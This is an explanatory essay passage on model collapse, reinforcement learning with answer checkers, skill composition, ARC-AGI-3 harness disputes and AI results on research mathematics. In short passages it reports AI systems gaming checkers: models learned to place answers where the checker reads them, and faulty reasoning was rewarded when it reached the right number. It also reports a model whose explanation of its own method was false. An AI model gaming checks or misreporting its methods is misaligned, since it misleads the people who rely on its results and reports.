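|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 | 84 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 | 18 |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If the process continues long enough, every sentence will be about the same bird, but that can take a very long time. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a 2024 analysis of simple cases like this one, the number of generations before a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

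Real models add errors of their own. The later models in Shumailov and colleagues' chain produced more text to which the first model would assign high probability, along with some that it would almost never produce. The researchers may have sped up the collapse by searching for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, because such a search removes unusual wording from the start.

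### Adding instead of replacing

On the web, generated text is added to human writing rather than replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of adding and replacing. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level, and had each model write a new collection of the same size to help train the next one. Log-loss on unseen original stories rose with every generation when the new collection replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier collections.

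In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the original stories with ever larger collections of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the growing amount of data was not the reason.

The researchers also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, generation i adds at most about 1/i² of that amount, and the total has a limit:

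1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, the error is 100 units if new data replaces the old and at most about 1.6 units if the data accumulates. If each generation instead trains on a larger collection of purely generated data than the last, generation i adds 1/i units, so the error is only 5.2 units after 100 generations but grows without limit.

Accumulation did not fully protect every kind of model. In a model that generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. The result for text is also limited because the "original" data, TinyStories, were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and contain few of the obscure facts that collapse would remove first. Still, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies have found the same benefit from keeping the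 original data. Model collapse is a real danger for a chain of models that each train only on the previous model's output, but this doesn't mean that some generated text on the web will ruin future models.

### What a checker adds

Developers also generate training text on purpose. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, released in 2025, is a small mathematics model trained further on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Researchers call this distillation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled model solved clearly more problems than the model it started from, whether it was allowed one attempt or many. This result shows that generated text can be good training material, but the distilled model learned from a better model, which is not quite the case Chiang had in mind. The harder question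 is whether a model can improve by training on its own output.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. Training it on all eight attempts would mean training it mostly on mistakes. If a program first checks the attempts against an answer key and discards the seven wrong ones, the remaining text is better than the model's average output. The improvement comes from the answer key. When an attempt has a one in eight chance of success, learning that it is correct provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information that its text did not contain.

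A test suite does the same for computer code, and a proof checker does it for mathematics, but nothing does it when a JPEG is saved again. The proof checker is an odd case because it contains only the rules of logic, which the model may well have read and could apply itself with unlimited time. With limited computing time it often can't, so it still learns something from the verdict that it could not have predicted. Finzi and colleagues' definition of information also takes a learner's limited time into account.

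Reinforcement learning on checkable answers turns this into a training method:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight.
2. A program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. Training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.
4. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, so nobody has to write out a solution. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) credits it with most of the recent progress in reasoning and coding models, which makes training on a model's own text standard practice now.

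Training with a checker improves only what the checker tests. If the checker tests only the final answer, training also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the early gains to models learning to put the answer where the checker reads it.

### Many attempts at the same problem

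After this training, models get many more problems right on the first attempt. To find out whether they can solve problems that were out of reach before, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, which is its pass@256. Pass@256 can rank two models in the opposite order from pass@1. Suppose that before training, a model solves one of a test's two problems 50 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 95 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26 to 47.5 per cent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

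Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions from before reinforcement learning) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new kinds of reasoning, whereas distillation can.

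Lucky guesses can't explain the overall pattern, though they could produce some correct answers on AIME. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems that they could judge. The results were similar for code, where a program that must pass a set of tests is very hard to guess.

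Yue and colleagues have less evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. They took 16 answers from each model on two AIME problems and found that the base model assigns a high probability to the trained model's answers. The idea that a solution is "already there" is also problematic because, as they acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful if a checker can pick out the correct solution, but if it needs 10²⁰ attempts, the claim that it could already solve the problem has no practical meaning.

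Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is only 0.6 per cent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98 per cent, the model will solve the problem more than half the time. It can then usually solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities in this way.

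### Why coverage falls, and whether it has to

Some of the losses that Yue and colleagues measured seem to come from training on problems the model can already solve. A model that has solved a problem in one of eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100 per cent on it, so further practice on it can make success more reliable but can't add to the set of problems the model can solve. Chen and colleagues argue that most training goes into such problems and narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their standard run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last three quarters of training raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

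*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solved, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a correct one. A model often fails to find a rare solution in eight attempts. If it has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it has a 93 per cent chance of failing all of the first eight.

Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems the model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table shows pass@256 as a percentage.

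| Test | Problems | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Concentrated on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method prevented the losses, so reinforcement learning does not have to shrink the set of solvable problems. The evidence that the set grew is much weaker, because the only large gain, on AIME, amounts to three problems, and each method had a single training run.

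The researchers also argue that ordinary training adds some abilities but loses more, so the average hides the gains. The three harder tests contain 976 problems, and the base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After ordinary training, the model could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 problems that the base model could. Many of these changes could be chance, since a model with a tiny probability of solving a problem may succeed in one set of 256 attempts and not in another. The researchers calculate that a change is unlikely to be chance only if one of the two versions solved the problem at least five times. Three of the 38 gains and 32 of the 152 losses meet this threshold, so the losses are well established but the gains are not.

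Coverage sometimes rises. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through training on school mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They nevertheless conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start. That is reasonable for the 94.5 per cent of problems it could already solve, but the rise is not evidence for it. Better evidence is that probes of the model's internal states detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 stages of training.

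### Old skills in new combinations

On ordinary mathematics problems, nobody can list everything the base model already knew. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using invented functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double every letter. The model first learned what each function does, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

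Afterwards the model could handle pairs of functions it had not practised together, and chains of more than two functions, which this training had not included. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these effects. But Yuan and colleagues report that the model did not learn to combine functions when reinforcement learning covered only single functions.

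That last result helps to explain apparently conflicting findings. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills and found strong gains on each, but limited success on problems that required combining two. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made of two linked parts and tested them on problems with three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent. Models apparently have to practise combining skills to become good at it, and the practice then helps with longer combinations.

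Length alone doesn't account for this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 3, 5 and 7 with (3 + 5) × 7. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and used arrangements of operations they had not practised. Some arrangements remained difficult even when they involved no more levels of calculation than others.

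Solving chains longer than any in training is extrapolation under the coverage definition, at least in length. It also suggests some abstraction, because the model seems to apply one way of combining functions to functions it had never combined. But the parts were familiar in every case. Accuracy on OMEGA stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found no new strategies in an experiment where they controlled which strategies the model had seen.

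In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with up to five steps. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the steps or backwards from the end, and each method suited one type of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60 per cent accuracy. A model trained on both methods chose between them at random at first. It learned which to use and reached at least 95 per cent, so learning to choose between the methods helped more here than getting better at either one.

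The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. Reinforcement learning can teach models to combine and choose between familiar methods, which lets them solve problems they could not solve before. None of the studies described here clearly shows a model learning a method it had no basis for. The studies used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they don't establish a limit for the largest models.

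### A compression of which dataset?

If a pretrained model is a compression of some text, that text is its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what the model might be compressing, because the model writes most of the text it is trained on, and that text changes as the model does. The text can also include millions of discarded attempts at mathematics problems, which there would be little reason to recover.

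The checker also contributes few bits. Chen and colleagues went through about 7,500 problems 20 times, with eight attempts at each problem every time, which gives about 1.2 million verdicts. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit on average, so together they carry at most 150 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size could hold about 3.2 gigabytes, some 20,000 times as much. Nearly all the information in the finished model must therefore come from earlier training. But a small number of bits can matter a great deal, as with the 1,000-bit program that could replace a long list of sums.

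*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a trained model's solutions resemble one another more closely on problems it practised than on new ones, so an outsider can tell the two apart by collecting its answers. The weights therefore also hold some information about particular practice problems, though not necessarily their wording, and this is memorization in the sense used earlier.

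A model trained by reinforcement learning is still largely a lossy compression of its pretraining text, because the training starts from the pretrained weights and adds comparatively little information. But feedback from the checker, which is not part of that text, can be the reason the model now solves a problem it used to fail. A distilled model's training data also includes the teacher's solutions.

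Chiang's proposed test, whether developers would train new models on generated text, is a poor one because a checker or a stronger teacher can supply what the model's own output lacks. Models now pass it, since developers routinely train on such text. But a model can learn from its verified solutions and still get an obscure poet's date of birth wrong, as a blurred copy would. Chiang was right that unchecked copying loses detail, and he allowed for a breakthrough. He may have had in mind something like reinforcement learning on generated answers, which works this way only where the answers can be checked.

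## Results on problems new to the model

The studies of how models combine familiar methods tested fairly small models on tasks whose parts the researchers had taught them. Outsiders cannot list what the largest models were trained on, so they look for problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data. They can write new puzzles and keep them secret, or use math problems that nobody is known to have solved.

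### Puzzles made to defeat memory

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the accompanying paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, according to *ARC-AGI Series* by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests. By this definition, a high score on a task that a system has practised at length is weak evidence of intelligence.

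Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. A very simple made-up puzzle could go like this:

1. In the first pair, the input has a red shape of three cells above a blue shape of five. The output has only the blue shape. The rule could be "keep blue", "keep the lower shape" or "keep the larger shape".
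2. In the second pair, a green shape of six cells lies above a blue shape of two, and only the green one remains. Of the three candidates, only "keep the larger shape" fits both pairs.
3. The test grid has four shapes in other colours. The solver has to draw the grid with only the largest.

Memorised answers don't help because each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that basic brute-force search could have reached 49 per cent on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, as early as 2020. Such a search tries combinations of ready-made operations until one reproduces the examples, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence of abstraction.

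The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how the three versions differ.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Still grids | Still grids | Small video games |
| Main difficulty | Finding a rule from a few examples | Applying several rules in sequence | Finding out the rules and the goal by playing |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

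In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The prompt tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model took:

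level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The ratio of baseline actions to model actions counts for at most 1.15, and later levels carry more weight. A score of 60 per cent therefore does not mean that a model finished 60 per cent of the games. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. This does not imply that a typical person could complete every one.

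### The course of the scores

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. The table combines the launch scores with later scores from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Score on private ARC-AGI-3 games (%) |
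|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 |

OpenAI publicized a much higher figure for Astra, 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize measured both figures, but it used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, discards the model's hidden reasoning after each action, so the model keeps only what it wrote in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense old material when the record gets long.

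TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8. When OpenAI ran Sol with settings similar to the adapter's, it reached 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In late October 2026, EconoTimes still gave the same two figures for Astra.

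Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark. The early tests support this distinction, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and zero on another with a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games. The adapter contains no advice about the games, so Astra's higher score with it suggests that many of the model's failures in the Standard harness came from losing conclusions it had already reached, rather than from being unable to reach them.

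With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. But the 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Rules in the model's notes

A score does not show whether Astra worked out a game's rules, but its notes are better evidence. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in the right order. It also recorded which cell to click for each operation. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none so precise.

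A model's account of its own method can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers described carrying the 1, but its circuit did not do this. Astra's notes are harder to dismiss because its later moves can depend on them. In the Standard harness, the hidden reasoning is gone by the next move, so the model can use a rule it discovered earlier only if it wrote the rule down or works it out again. Researchers could test directly whether the model relies on its notes by altering one and checking whether the next moves change to match.

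In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) regards the notes as vindication, because he has argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says that its games, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and definite goals.

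### What Chollet now says

Before o3, Chollet held that language models only memorize and interpolate. In an early 2025 remark that Willison quotes, he wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is his term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He added that passing shows little about how much of it the system has.

Chollet did not credit this to larger language models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, says that base models can only memorize and interpolate, and that even the newest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It attributes the change to test-time reasoning, in which a model works on the problem before it answers. So in Chollet's view, developers added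 reasoning to models that otherwise still interpolate.

This separation is not entirely clean, because the same weights produce the reasoning, and reinforcement learning changed them to produce it well. The setting that controls reasoning doesn't mark a clear boundary either. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning but only 17.5 per cent with a little. Perhaps, without hidden reasoning, it reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness preserved. Astra is not a base model even with this setting, so the result does not refute the paper's claims about base models.

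Chollet also thinks the new systems have limits. According to the paper, they can automate a field only if the base model contains enough knowledge of it and something can check the answers exactly. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East before Astra's results, he said that models fail at the games because they rely on memorization and retrieval and have never played anything similar.

That no longer describes the best model. It is harder to say whether the change is what it appears to be, because Chollet had given two possible explanations for a rapid rise in scores before it happened. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a reply to intenex on Hacker News, he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year and said that scores would rise quickly if companies targeted it. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view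 that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He evidently does not attribute the whole rise to targeting.

### Training on similar puzzles

A company can prepare a model for a private test without seeing the test. It has a model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, the training data may contain many that closely resemble one on the private test.

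The ARC Prize team believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. Their evidence includes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only numbers and did not name the benchmark. These labels match the benchmark's own colour code, so the model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, though not necessarily on the private puzzles.

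The rise to 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is thus weak evidence of extrapolation, because training may have covered that kind of puzzle very well. This objection weakens the case for abstraction less, because a model still has to find the rule of each new puzzle from a few examples, however many puzzles it has practised. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network on thousands of regression tasks, and it learned a method that worked on new tasks of the same family. Practice on puzzles could have a similar effect.

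For ARC-AGI-3, the designers released only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different. They also used a compression test to check that the games differed from one another. If two games each need a 400-line solution program, but a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both, the games share so much that they probably do not count as distinct. This test guards against repetition within the benchmark, but it can't measure how similar a private game is to games that a company may have generated for training.

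Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public. The Decoder notes that the company could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The coverage account of interpolation would also predict it, although two games are a small sample.

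The same suspicion applies to Astra, which came out six weeks after Opus 5. ARC Prize's precautions make it unlikely that Astra was trained on the private games, and a general habit of exploring and recording rules would be a real ability even if it came from training on games. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show how far that ability extends beyond similar games.

### Many attempts with a checker

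A system may also succeed by trying many answers until one passes a check. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 worked this way. Each puzzle includes example pairs, so a program can run a proposed rule on them and discard it if the output is wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 discourages blind trial and error. Every attempt inside a game counts as an action, the scoring formula squares the penalty, and the designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Astra, with the adapter, took on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It could still compare many plans in its reasoning, which doesn't count towards the score. But comparing plans this way helps only if the model has correctly worked out the game's rules, which is the main difficulty.

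A checker can do more in mathematics, where a model can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The model can make many attempts and submit only a proof that passes. But the checker's verdict adds little information, about 10 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The model supplies the rest by narrowing an astronomical number of possible texts to a range in which one in a thousand is a valid proof. A checker that responds to every step helps more, but the model must still propose steps worth checking. Repeated attempts can therefore explain why a model solves a problem it usually fails, but they don't explain how it was able to produce the successful proof.

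### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Epoch later corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. On the corrected set, Astra solved 42 of 43 problems, or 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. Astra then solved the remaining problem.

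These problems already have known answers, so even those that are new to a model may need only published methods. FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set, consists of 68 open problems of the kind posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt could cost up to $300, and a solution counted only if Lean had verified its proof. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra was the only model to solve two (3 per cent). Additional runs, which cost more than $220,000, did not count towards the score.

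Open problems are harder on average because people have tried them and failed, so the fall from 98 to 3 per cent cannot be put down to novelty alone. The two problems the model solved are more informative than the 66 it failed. If nobody had proved them before, the model cannot have recalled the proofs. A small doubt remains, because "open" means that specialists know of no solution, and there may be one in an old paper that they have missed.

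On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". They include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released". Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors.

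The number of manuscripts means little until specialists have read them. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the theorem is new or interesting. OpenAI also chose what to publish. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted, so there is no rate to compare with the two out of 68, where the number of problems and the budget were fixed.

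### Unpublished work in the prompt

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the story in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?"

A search of the published literature could not have settled this because, if the group's account is right, the findings were not in any paper and reached Claude through something a user gave it. Even a complete list of the pretraining documents might not have included them. Claude's contribution still may not have depended on the group's work, since a model can independently reach a result that someone has told it in another conversation. To find out, an investigator would need records of what was in the model's context and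 of any user conversations used in its later training.

The objection applies to scientific collaborations in general, because researchers bring their own data and half-formed ideas to a model, and it can be hard to separate those from what the model adds. It is weaker against tests with fixed inputs. ARC Prize publishes its prompt, which contains nothing about how to win. Giving a model only the statement of an open problem and recording the whole run would exclude hints in the same way. Press releases about discoveries usually don't include such a record.

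### New results from old methods

Even if a model produces a correct, previously unknown proof without hints in the prompt, a critic can say that it only recombined methods from its training text. This is probably true of many such proofs, but it is also true of most proofs by people, who rarely invent a method and usually find a new use for several old ones.

Recombination can also be very difficult. With 1,000 known techniques, there are 10¹⁵ ways to choose five in order. Nearly all of them fail, and a budget of $300 is too small to try them all. A model that finds a sequence that works must have some way of selecting techniques that suit the problem. Practice in combining methods may help develop this ability, as Yuan and colleagues' results suggest, although their model had already learned every function it had to combine.

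The objection that a model only recombines known parts is worth making only if the critic says in advance what the parts are. Every proof in Lean combines a few basic rules of logic, and every sentence combines known words. If parts can be that small, every result counts as recombination, and we learn nothing about language models from the objection. Experts could test it if the parts were named methods, such as a particular way of bounding a sum, by checking whether any step of a proof uses a method they cannot find in earlier work.

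Whether a new proof counts as extrapolation also depends on whether we compare whole problems or single steps, since the training data may contain no similar problem yet cover every step. The same difficulty arose with adding twenty-digit numbers. A lookup table of finished solutions could not produce the successes on private games and open problems. These successes also refute the claim that models must fail on any problem that, taken as a whole, is unlike those in their training data. They do not show whether the model went beyond the methods in that data or drew very widely on them.

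Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by training a large model only on mathematics from before some technique was invented, then giving it problems that people solved with that technique. They would see whether the model solves them, with that technique or another. They would have to exclude every later text that uses the idea under another name, and train a model from scratch at great expense.
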